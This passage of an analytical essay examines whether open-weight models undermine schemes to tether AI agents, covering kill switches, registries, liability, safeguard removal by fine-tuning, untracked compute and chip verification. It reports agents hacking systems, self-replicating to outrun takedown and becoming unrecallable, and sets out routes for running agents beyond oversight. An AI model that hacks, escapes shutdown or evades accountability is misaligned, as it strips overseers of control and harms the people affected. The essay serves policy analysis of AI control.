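# Does the spread of open-weight AI models make it pointless to tether closed-model agents?

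## What tethering an AI agent means, and the objection from open weights

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a payment card. The model replies with an action, the software carries it out and reports the result, and the model picks its next action. This often continues for hours without anyone approving the steps. In their August 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson reduce an agent to a "while loop", a script that keeps calling a model.

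The script calls a set of weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners, and everyone else can only send the model requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, change them and run them "without going through the company that built them" (*Responsibility follows control*, dri.es). *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) discusses examples of both kinds, including Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which is closed, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which is open.

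In 2026, some lawyers, economists and AI researchers proposed ways to tether AI agents. An agent is tethered if it depends on an identifiable party who can stop it or must answer for it. The obvious objection is that open-weight models make tethering pointless, because the people most likely to cause harm will download a model and run it where nobody is monitoring it. The strength of this objection depends heavily on the kind of tether and on what "pointless" means.

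### Three kinds of tether

The custody tether exists because the developer alone holds and runs the weights. A subscription agent that answers its owner's email and books train tickets, for example, runs in a data centre under the developer's control. If the developer closes the account, the agent stops immediately, even in the middle of a task. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that as a last resort somebody could have walked up to those computers and "pulled the plug". Stopping an agent this way requires no court order or cooperation from its user, but it works only as long as no copy of the weights gets out.

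Besides a model, though, an agent needs a machine to run on, accounts with the websites it uses, and usually some way to pay. The service tether is its dependence on companies that supply these things and know who their customers are. Banks, for example, must establish who stands behind each account under "Know Your Customer" rules. If a bank freezes the card, the ticket-booking agent can't buy tickets, even though its model still works. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) observe that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would grade the requirements for agents in the same way, asking for more before an agent opens an account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological material. Ball, similarly, wants to protect anonymous speech but thinks nobody should be able to hold an anonymous Amazon Web Services account with access to large-scale computing.

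The legal tether is a named person or company that is legally liable for what the agent does. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports the case of an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The person who lost the place cannot sue the agent, but can try to sue the man who ran it and the company that supplied it. A company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to test for it before release.

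It is not yet clear how well the legal tether holds. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, is encouraged by California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and the state therefore knew whom to sue. But California filed the suit only on 16 November 2026, and knowing whom to sue does not guarantee that it will win. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy unveiled in October 2026 would settle one question of liability by making the companies behind agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems.

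An agent can lose one of these tethers and keep the others. Sellers of "agentic wallets", which let an agent hold and spend cryptocurrency, often claim that a wallet makes the agent autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects this claim because the wallet removes only the bank's control, and whoever operates the model or the servers can still shut them down. In other cases, the owner is known but has lost control of the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer in which the agent generates its own cryptographic keys. Nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can extract those keys or sign in its place. On one such system, Spore.fun, agents have held their own wallets and social-media accounts since 2024, issued tokens to fund themselves, and created successor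 agents. Even if the person who launched one of these agents can be identified, that person may be unable to recall it.

An agent is untethered when no identifiable party can stop it and none has to answer for it. A self-sovereign agent goes further, and also pays for and maintains its own operation. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, lay out four levels on the way there. At level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the money, and can end everything by revoking a password. A level 2 agent earns its keep. Its expected revenue at least covers the cost of running the model, renting servers, using tools, paying transaction fees and retrying what failed:

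E[R] ≥ C_op

Such an agent no longer needs a sponsor, but it still runs on a particular host, which can switch it off however much money it has. At level 3, the agent copies itself onto new hosts faster than anyone takes the copies down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown), so shutting it down on one host does not stop it. A level 4 agent also rewrites its own tactics and code as platforms respond to it. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no agent had completed the whole progression. In November, Lopez knew of no documented case of an agent that had copied itself to an independent server with a wallet only it controlled, though he thought no current technology would prevent it.

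### Who proposes what

Shruti Rajagopalan, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, sets out one of the fuller schemes in a July 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. Rajagopalan distinguishes three kinds of deployment: one firm builds and deploys the agent, the developer and deployer are separate but known, or nobody can identify either. Rajagopalan then applies agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability to each. All five doctrines fail in the third case because there is no one to bear the responsibility.

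Rajagopalan's remedy borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and lorries. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. In the part about ships, which Cowen and Pearson quote, an agent that cannot show a registration would be a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful, and every compliant provider may refuse it". Such a ship becomes less useful as more ports turn it away, so nobody has to catch it on the high seas. The scheme therefore uses the service tether to restore the legal one, and it depends on providers actually refusing unregistered agents, not just being allowed to.

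Several other proposals also aim to tie each agent to a person. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identity and compare it to Know Your Customer rules. They propose to establish it through a new kind of company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. An agent would have to present the company's digital certificate before its actions counted in law. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, also argues for registering and identifying autonomous agents.

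The scheme that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu report from a workshop in August 2026 works like a licence plate. An agent registers with a third party and "tethers" itself to a principal, the legal person it acts for. In return it receives an identifier that reveals nothing by itself but that the registry can trace. A shop or bank dealing with the agent may ignore the identifier, check only that one exists, or ask for details such as what the principal has authorised. This protects privacy and needs no new law. Because checking is optional, the identifier restrains an agent only where someone checks it.

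Cowen and Pearson start from the agents that such schemes miss. They ask whether an untethered agent might behave better if it had to hold capital that a court could seize, much as capital requirements make banks more careful, though they explore the idea without recommending it. By "untethered" they mean that there is "no meaningful or actionable way to trace the actions back" to an accountable human or institution. This test is narrower than dependence because it covers only the legal tether. If an agent's operator rents a server under a false name and nobody can trace the agent, Cowen and Pearson would call it untethered, even though the hosting company can switch it off as soon as a complaint arrives. The sealed agent with a known deployer, by contrast, is traceable but hard for its deployer to stop.

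The difference matters for the objection from open weights. Anonymity is easy to get, so if a tether were only traceability, a downloaded model and a false name would do much to remove it. Dependence on computing power and money is harder to escape. Cowen and Pearson rely on that dependence when they discuss enforcement. They write that the clearest place to start demanding credentials is compute, since no AI system can function without it.

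Ball also wants agents to have persistent identities, which he compares to the Social Security numbers Americans receive as children and keep for life. He thinks other parties should be able to see that an agent belongs to a particular user. Agents without an owner would have their own identifiers, so that the authorities could blacklist the criminal ones and freeze their assets while the lawful ones went on trading. Unlike the others, Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable, that "banning open source" would not prevent them, and that a complete ban on them would probably make matters worse. He would use tethering to sort agents that he assumes will exist anyway. If he is right, the fact that some agents escape tethering is no objection to his scheme, though it may still be one to schemes that promise more.

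### The objection, step by step

All these schemes need somebody to register, to refuse service, or to turn up in court. The objection is that the dangerous cases will supply no such person:

1. Capable weights are public, and nobody can recall them.
2. People can run them on unverified hardware, meaning computing equipment whose owner and use no accountable party checks.
3. Tethers therefore bind only compliant deployments.
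4. The danger lies in the others.

The conclusion is that tethering agents built on closed models is pointless.

Hardly anyone disputes that release is irreversible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that nobody can withdraw weights after their release, and that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights spread around the world in minutes, and adds that stripping out a model's safety features sometimes takes only minutes. The word "capable" in the first premise is more open to dispute. Amodei says that copying from American models can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but whether that is close enough depends on the harm. A model can write convincing scam emails with much less capability than it would need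 to break into a well-defended network.

Cowen and Pearson, who favor tethers, concede the objection's point about hardware. They grant in a footnote to their essay that registration at the point of renting computing power would miss agents that run open-source models on their own machines. But the third premise follows only if an agent on a private machine can also get everything else it needs without dealing with anyone who checks. That is easy to imagine for an agent that reads files and writes code, but less obvious for one that has to receive and spend money.

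The fourth premise concerns where harm comes from, and there is little evidence for or against it. Amodei uses similar reasoning when he argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Ball has met people, some of them well-resourced, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation can never be unsafe. This makes it credible that some of the danger lies outside any registration scheme, but it doesn't show that nearly all of it does. The premise also locates danger in the intentions of whoever runs the agent. That leaves out misaligned agents, which pursue ends that neither their developer nor their user intended, and which an entirely law-abiding company can deploy.

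The objection also rests on an unstated assumption that open models can substitute for closed ones. This makes it different from a better-known argument, reported by MacCarthy, that safety controls on open models are pointless because users will remove them. Downloading Kimi K3 doesn't weaken the control that OpenAI or Anthropic has over its own agents. It makes their tethers pointless only if whoever the tethers would have stopped is able and willing to do the same damage with the downloaded model. That is plausible for a determined fraudster, but less so for a misaligned agent, which doesn't choose the weights it runs on.

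### What the proponents concede

Proponents of tethers concede a fair amount of this. Cowen and Pearson list providers that refuse to comply, privately owned hardware and stolen credentials as ways around their scheme, and conclude that it would catch the agent "that was mostly law-abiding to begin with". Qu and colleagues, who describe the problem more than they propose a solution, expect regulation to reduce compliant deployments without eliminating anonymous ones. They write that centralised control by cloud companies, platforms and governments affects "prevalence, not existence".

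James Broughel replied to Cowen and Pearson that the burden of any regulation normally falls on those who comply, while those who operate covertly escape it. People get past Know Your Customer rules with faked identities, and set up shell companies with no assets and no human being behind them, yet nobody treats this as a reason to abandon the rules. Broughel would judge a regime by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. He also explains that a rule can affect an agent with no owner because it applies to the companies the agent deals with, which do have owners and face liability if they serve an unregistered agent.

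MacCarthy makes a parallel argument about banning dangerous open models. Opponents of gun control say that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, but governments have banned guns anyway, and public safety has benefited. The comparison is weaker than Broughel's because guns are much harder to copy than files.

Both replies show that a rule can be useful even if some people evade it, but neither shows that this rule would do much good. Evasion is widespread in finance, Broughel's main example. Cowen and Pearson cite a 2011 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which found that less than 1% of laundered criminal proceeds is seized. They think the law works anyway because most people choose to comply most of the time, and nobody knows yet whether agents will do the same. How much evasion matters also depends on what one evader can do. A money launderer can't make copies of himself,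 but Qu and colleagues argue that even a few self-sovereign agents, able to copy themselves and hard to shut down, could have effects far out of proportion to their number, as early malware and botnets did. Broughel acknowledges that AI could make evasion a much bigger problem, and that if fully untethered agents become common, they will be mostly beyond the reach of policies like this one.

### Three meanings of "pointless"

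Someone who calls tethers pointless could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. Let R be the harm that tethers prevent, minus any harm they cause by pushing agents or their users toward worse alternatives. Let C be the expense, loss of privacy and inconvenience that tethers cause, measured on the same scale as R.

- Tethers do not reduce risk at all: R = 0.
- They reduce it by less than they cost: 0 < R < C.
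- They increase it: R < 0.

The four premises mainly concern the first claim. If all the danger came from deployments that tethers cannot reach, tethers would prevent none of it. If only most of it does, R is small but positive, and the objector also has to address the drawbacks of tethering, which the premises don't cover.

Tethering has drawbacks. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that central registries could expose sensitive information about agents and the people behind them, and that people would face the nuisance of proving they are not machines. They also judge that extending Know Your Customer rules across the economy would be onerous and hard to do uniformly. Cowen and Pearson note that when an agent must hold capital as security, nobody can put that capital to productive use. Enforcement through intermediaries has also gone wrong before. Broughel recalls Operation Choke Point,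 in which the US Justice Department pressed banks from 2013 to 2017 to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. He blames the choice of targets and not the technique, but officials can misuse a power to have someone cut off from banking and computing, and that possibility belongs in C.

The proponents themselves describe several ways in which tethers could increase risk. Ball worries that a total ban would deny self-sovereign agents any lawful work and so push them towards crime, and he compares it to the War on Drugs. Hadfield and colleagues fear that strict limits on payments would drive agents to cryptocurrency, which has no identity checks and no way to reverse transactions. Cowen and Pearson imagine an 80% capital requirement for American banks, which would shift much lending to less regulated lenders. They also compare an unreliable kill switch to antibiotics. If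 the switch stops most untethered agents but misses a few, those few can keep copying themselves, and the ability to evade the switch spreads.

These are arguments from analogy, and most of them concern harsh versions of a tether, such as a ban, a very high capital requirement or a death sentence. They are a reason to be careful about how tight to make a tether, but a weaker reason to have none. They also have little bearing on the custody tether, which a developer of closed models maintains as a normal part of its business, whether or not any law requires it.

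### What open weights remove and what they only weaken

Publishing a model's weights removes the custody tether on that model. Its developer can no longer close an account, see what the agent is doing or withdraw the model. The owner of the machine running the agent can still shut it down, but that owner may be someone who can't be identified and who wants the agent to keep running. Publishing one model's weights does not affect the custody tether on closed models.

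Open weights weaken the legal tether but don't remove it. If the Australian had run a downloaded model on his own computer, he would have been just as responsible for what happened to the fitness class. He would have been harder to find, though, because no AI company would have had a record of his requests, and it would have been less clear who else was to blame. Cowen and Pearson raise the case of a model that one person created and another fine-tuned or merged with a third party's model. But most of the ways they list for an agent to become untraceable can also happen with closed models. The agent's creator may die, disappear or live in North Korea. Its owner may be a shell company with nothing to seize. It may come from a chain of subagents too long for anyone to trace.

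How much of the service tether remains depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on a rented server, the host can still switch it off, and a host that checks its customers' identities can also say whose agent it was. Qu and colleagues name services that accept cryptocurrency for access to models, and point to emerging ones that do the same for cloud computing. A host that takes such payments without checking identities can still stop an agent but may be unable to tell a court who the customer was. Cowen and Pearson answer that computing power, hardware and energy all come from human sellers who want human money, so even a hidden economy of agents must become visible somewhere. That is a good answer for an agent that must buy its own computing. If the agent runs on its operator's own machine and electricity, there is no such purchase to intercept, and the service tether is limited to the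 accounts and payments the task requires.

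## How an open-weight agent runs without any intermediary

To run an agent at home, an operator needs a copy of a model's weights, a machine with enough memory to hold them, agent software, and electricity. Most tasks also require an internet connection, and the agent may need money. Different parties supply these things, and open weights make tethering pointless only if none of them can act as a check, because a single supplier who checks customers and can refuse them is enough to keep some tether in place.

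### Why nobody can take the weights back

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can change it or stop offering it. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI and Hugging Face both withdrew it, new users would have more trouble finding it, but existing copies would still work and their owners could share them.

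Monitoring also fails, because a downloaded model runs on its owner's machine and sends no data to the developer. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many people or groups in several countries before reaching users, which further weakens the legal tether.

Even the original developer doesn't have to be a company. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, give the example of Covenant-72B, a model that participants with no reason to trust one another trained together over the public internet. It has 72 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. For now, the strongest open models come from companies that a government could find, so laws on open-weight release would have someone to apply to.

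### Why built-in safeguards come off

A model's safeguards could partly substitute for a tether. If a downloaded model reliably refused to help with a crime, it would matter less that nobody could stop the agent that runs on it.

Some safeguards are separate programs, such as a filter that reads each request and blocks dangerous ones. Whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter too. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and remove the refusals. This takes little data because the refusal training left the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and hacking in place, so the fine-tuning only has to make it answer.

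Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference this makes. They took models from two open families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and tested them before and after removing the safeguards. Their score multiplies two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

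Suppose a model answers 70% of the test questions correctly but complies with only 10% of dangerous requests. Its score is the product, 0.07. If fine-tuning makes it comply with every request and leaves its knowledge intact, the score rises to 0.70. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between the two scores widens as models get larger, presumably because larger models know more and refusals had hidden that knowledge. The models they tested are now old, and a multiple-choice test is a rough proxy for the ability to help with a real weapon. But the largest open models of 2026 have several times as many parameters as the largest in the study, so their gap could be wider still.

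An operator may not have to do the fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say people have already published thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the process laborious.

The most durable approach they discuss is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has less to unlock. Developers have had some success with this for biology, although one attempt on gpt-oss didn't work. It is less clear that it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. That is a serious limitation for agents, since one of the main fears about them is that they will break into other people's systems.

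### How much memory a model needs

A model has to fit in a machine's fast memory to run at a useful speed. The minimum is easy to work out:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, while training a model. To run it, they or their users often round each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which loses a little accuracy and saves three quarters of the memory. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each. A common kind of accelerator, the specialised chip that runs AI models in data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs 18 of them.

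The same calculation works for the other large models that the investor Tunguz (2026) listed among the open releases of July 2026, and for a model small enough to run at home:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Accelerators of 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 975 billion | 488 GB | 7 |
| Qwen 3.8 (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 1.2 TB | 15 |
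| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 18 |

These figures are minimums, because a model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and an agent on a long task accumulates a lot of text. But newer accelerators hold more. AMD calculates that K3 fits in a single server with eight of its MI355X accelerators, which have 288 gigabytes each, with room left over. Northflank, a company that helps customers run open models, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for production use, but that advice is for serving many users at once. Somebody running one agent could manage with far fewer.

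K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. This reduces computation but not memory, because the selection changes from token to token and the model needs access to all its parameters. An owner could keep the weights on an ordinary disk and load them as needed, but 104 billion parameters take up 52 gigabytes, and a disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds to load them for each token. A task that required the agent to write 10,000 tokens would take more than 14 hours. An ordinary computer can therefore run K3, but too slowly for most of the work people want agents to do.

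### What runs at home

A 27-billion-parameter model, by contrast, takes up less than half of the 32 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card. Hu and Rong mention a model of this size running on a Mac Mini.

In *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter about running models at home, ailocal put the limit for a single home machine at about 128 gigabytes of memory and predicted in August 2026 that it would last at least until the end of the year. At 4 bits per parameter, that is enough for a model with 256 billion parameters, about an eleventh the size of K3. Some of the newsletter's readers connect several machines to get past the limit, but K3 would need at least eleven.

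Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that a single top gaming card, for less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best released models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) was less optimistic, forecasting that one RTX 5090 would take roughly 18 months to match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models at the time. If he is right, home users would be about a year and a half behind the best open models and further behind the best closed ones. Osman is an enthusiast for local AI and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay. For long agent tasks, where a high benchmark score helps less, a lag of more than a year seems the safer guess.

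"Capable" in the objection's first premise therefore covers two situations. Someone with a gaming graphics card can privately run a model about as good as the best models from a year or more ago, but running the best open model requires buying a server that costs far more, or renting one.

### Software, power, connection and money

The agent software, often called the "harness", is the easiest part to run without an intermediary. OpenAI controls ChatGPT's harness, and users can't alter its restrictions. Open-source harnesses such as OpenClaw and ElizaOS can't enforce a tether. Hu and Rong write that anyone can copy the code, change it and publish the result within hours, and that variants multiply faster than any licensing scheme could track them.

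Electricity companies know who their customers are, so they could in theory supply a service tether. But they see only how much power a customer uses. A gaming computer that draws 600 watts around the clock uses about 14 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly half as much as an average American home. Eighteen accelerators would draw about 18 kilowatts, which would stand out in a flat but not in a workshop or an office building.

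The internet connection matters more because, although the model can run without one, an offline agent can't do much to anybody else. An internet provider usually knows who its subscriber is and can cut them off, and the websites an agent visits can block it. This service tether works only after somebody has noticed the harm and traced the agent, whereas a closed model's developer can sometimes see a problem in the requests.

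An agent that somebody runs at home may not need any money, since its operator pays the electricity bill. If it does need to buy things, it can avoid a bank's checks by using a cryptocurrency wallet, and Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level. But companies can still make the money in it harder to spend. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* mentions that the issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can freeze them, and that trading sites can refuse to deal with an agent.

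### How much hardware nobody checks

Unverified hardware includes private machines, computing markets where customers don't have to identify themselves, and data centres in countries whose authorities won't cooperate. Nobody has a good count of it. The closest is Epoch AI's inventory of AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use that inventory in *How to Catch a GPU* to examine how small a hidden facility would have to be for inspectors to miss it.

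Epoch counted 20.2 million accelerators worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of accelerators have no known owner.

These numbers could be misleading in either direction, because a known owner may rent an accelerator without checking who is using it to run an untethered agent, while an unknown owner may be a small company that would comply with a court order the same day. Like Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, the count also leaves out gaming cards, which most private operators would use.

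Searching for undeclared machines is impractical at this scale. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 accelerators, mainly by their cooling equipment, but might miss smaller ones. One copy of K3 needs less than a five-hundredth of that power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if inspectors had to worry about ever smaller facilities, they could still monitor declared chips and track new ones from the factory, but finding hidden ones would become intractable.

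Permissionless computing markets, such as Akash and io.net, let anyone offer or buy computing power, and software matches the two sides. Some networks combine this with the sealed environments that prevent a machine's owner from observing what it is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds that decentralised infrastructure has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI, and that its advocates have concentrated on showing that it works without showing that it is cheap. Hu and Rong reply that it doesn't have to be popular, because as long as the option exists, an agent can move there when a conventional cloud company puts pressure on it. That is plausible for a small model, but a model like K3 needs a whole server of closely connected accelerators, and a market of other people's spare graphics cards is less likely to have one free.

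Ordinary server rental may be the more important gap. The rental marketplace Vast.ai advertises on its *Kimi K3* page that customers can rent servers big enough for the model and pay only for the computing they use. An operator who does this has an intermediary again, but few schemes for controlling AI hardware would make that intermediary check its customers. Only two of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include Know Your Customer rules for computing providers.

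The third kind of unverified hardware is hardware that some governments can inspect and others can't. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that smugglers divert AI chips to countries where American rules forbid them, including China, though it can't establish how many. The Chinese government can inspect a data centre in China whenever it likes, but an American court that wants an agent there switched off needs someone in China to agree.

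### Where proposals to verify chips stand

The most advanced American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. It would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way to check where the chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, statements from the companies involved, and a signal the chip sends when it comes online.

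A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this as a new way to enforce export controls that existing technology could support, and as far less invasive than an inspection.

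The industry has been inconsistent about whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's own staff had assured him in technical discussions that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. CSET also thinks the checks are feasible, at a "non-trivial" cost. It expects them to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks their significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

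The bill has not become law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026) submitted an amendment in the House in June that would begin with a government assessment of the possible mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported in mid-November that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December. Rehman, who has no legal training, read the version that a House committee passed in March and noticed that it gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. It also specifies "periodic" inspections, although surprise inspections would be harder to cheat.

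Even a strict version would do little about untethered agents. The passage Rehman quotes applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it doesn't cover an accelerator that never leaves the United States. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft it analysed explicitly excludes consumer hardware. A location check also establishes only where a chip is, so a chip in an Ohio server would pass even if an agent were using it to commit fraud.

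Foster's next idea comes closer to a tether. According to Newsroom America, he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator and a check before the chip could connect. This would link each machine to a named operator, turning the hardware into a service tether. The bill would probably not cover gaming cards or accelerators already in private hands. If governments tracked every new accelerator from the factory, the hidden ones would gradually become obsolete, but this would take years, and the second premise is true in the meantime.

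### What people have run so far

The most common examples are hobbyists' agents. Qu and colleagues report that people have set OpenClaw agents to trade and to find freelance work. Many of these agents are less independent than they look, because OpenClaw also works with closed models, and an agent escapes the custody tether only if its owner has chosen an open one.

It is not clear that such agents can pay for themselves. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite an open model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous work. At that rate, the blogging agent would have had about $32 left for servers, tools, fees and failed attempts. The two figures come from different systems, so they only illustrate how thin the margin could be.

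Qu and colleagues were sceptical about earnings in April 2026, partly because of the original results of the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. The best agent in those results produced acceptable work only 2.5% of the time. That evidence is out of date, since Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But Fable 5.2 is a closed model, so an agent can earn its living with it only as long as Anthropic allows, and an untethered agent has to use an open model instead.

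The agents on Spore.fun, which fund themselves by issuing tokens, come closest to an exception. Each creates offspring once the total value of its tokens passes a threshold. The offspring differ randomly from their parent, for example in how often they post and how their prompts are written. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reports that some lineages have survived and others have died out under market pressure. An agent that can't pay for its next transaction freezes, but anyone can restart it by sending it money.

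This shows that software can hold money, pay for its computing and reproduce without a person approving each step. It is weaker evidence that an agent can support itself by working, because the money comes from people who buy tokens, presumably in part for the novelty of an AI that issues them.

### Agents that a person runs and agents that nobody runs

Qu and colleagues base their four levels on four conditions: an agent must work without a human watching, pay its own expenses, be able to move or copy itself, and adapt its own methods. An agent that a person runs at home has to meet only the first, because its owner pays the bills, restarts it after a crash and fixes it when a website changes. Anyone with a gaming graphics card can therefore run a private agent now. Qu and colleagues still saw unsolved problems with ownerless agents, including small errors that build up over long tasks and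 self-modifications that break what used to work.

The two kinds are also hard to control for different reasons. Hu and Rong distinguish an "accountability gap", where nobody can identify the person responsible, from an "incapacitation gap", where the person is known but can't stop the system. A private agent usually creates only the first gap. If the police find its owner, they can make an arrest and unplug the machine. Hu and Rong's example of the second gap is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service on the Ethereum blockchain. It kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison.

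The comparison with Tornado Cash has limits. Tornado Cash is a small program that thousands of computers run as part of Ethereum. A large AI model needs accelerators, which somebody owns and which cost money every hour, so an agent can run out of money in a way that Tornado Cash can't. Also, not everyone who launches a self-funding agent will want to give up control of it. Qu and colleagues expect developers of the first such agents to profit by sharing a wallet with the agent or taking a portion of its earnings. A developer who shares the wallet can cut off the agent's funds, and payments to a developer may give investigators something to trace.

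An agent can also lose its owner by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which is partly fiction set in 2035, describes a family that has a death certificate and a court order but nobody to serve them on, while the dead man's agent keeps trading. No such case is on record, but sealed agents with their own wallets already exist, and people regularly die or lose their keys.

An ownerless agent has to keep renting machines from strangers, so it is more exposed to the service tether than a hobbyist's agent is, at least where those strangers check who they are dealing with. Breaking into other people's machines would be another way to get computing power, and Palisade Research has tested whether models can copy themselves this way. The hobbyist's agent is much easier to set up and needs far less from anyone else, but it has an owner whom the law can punish.

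## How far open models trail closed ones

A private agent has to run on an open model, and the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most recent estimates fall between three and seven months, but they measure different things, and the shorter ones probably understate the lag.

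### How to measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the gap is to take an open model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for the major open releases since May 2024. He used the Progress Index, on which the testing company Artificial Analysis scores models from different years on a common scale.

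His main example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and on 3 December it was still the best open model:

lag at release = 4 November − 1 September = 64 days

lag a month later = 3 December − 1 September = 93 days

Both figures are right. The first is how long people waited for a downloadable model as good as Fable 5.1, and it is fixed because that wait is over. The second is how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open model, and it grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. If an open model arrives with a lag of L days and stays the best for T days, the average lag over that time is L + T/2, or 78.5 days for K3.1 Pro's first 29 days. Studies that average the lag over time therefore tend to report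 longer lags than studies that look only at release dates.

Neither figure predicts how long open models will take to match the best closed model. On 3 December that was Claude Fable 5.2, a recent model with a score of 368, and no open model had yet matched it.

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began offering the model as a service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Using the earlier date would give a lag of 52 days. But the later date is the one that matters for tethers, because for those 12 days K3.1 Pro was a closed model and Moonshot could have cut off anyone who used it.

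### Estimates of general ability

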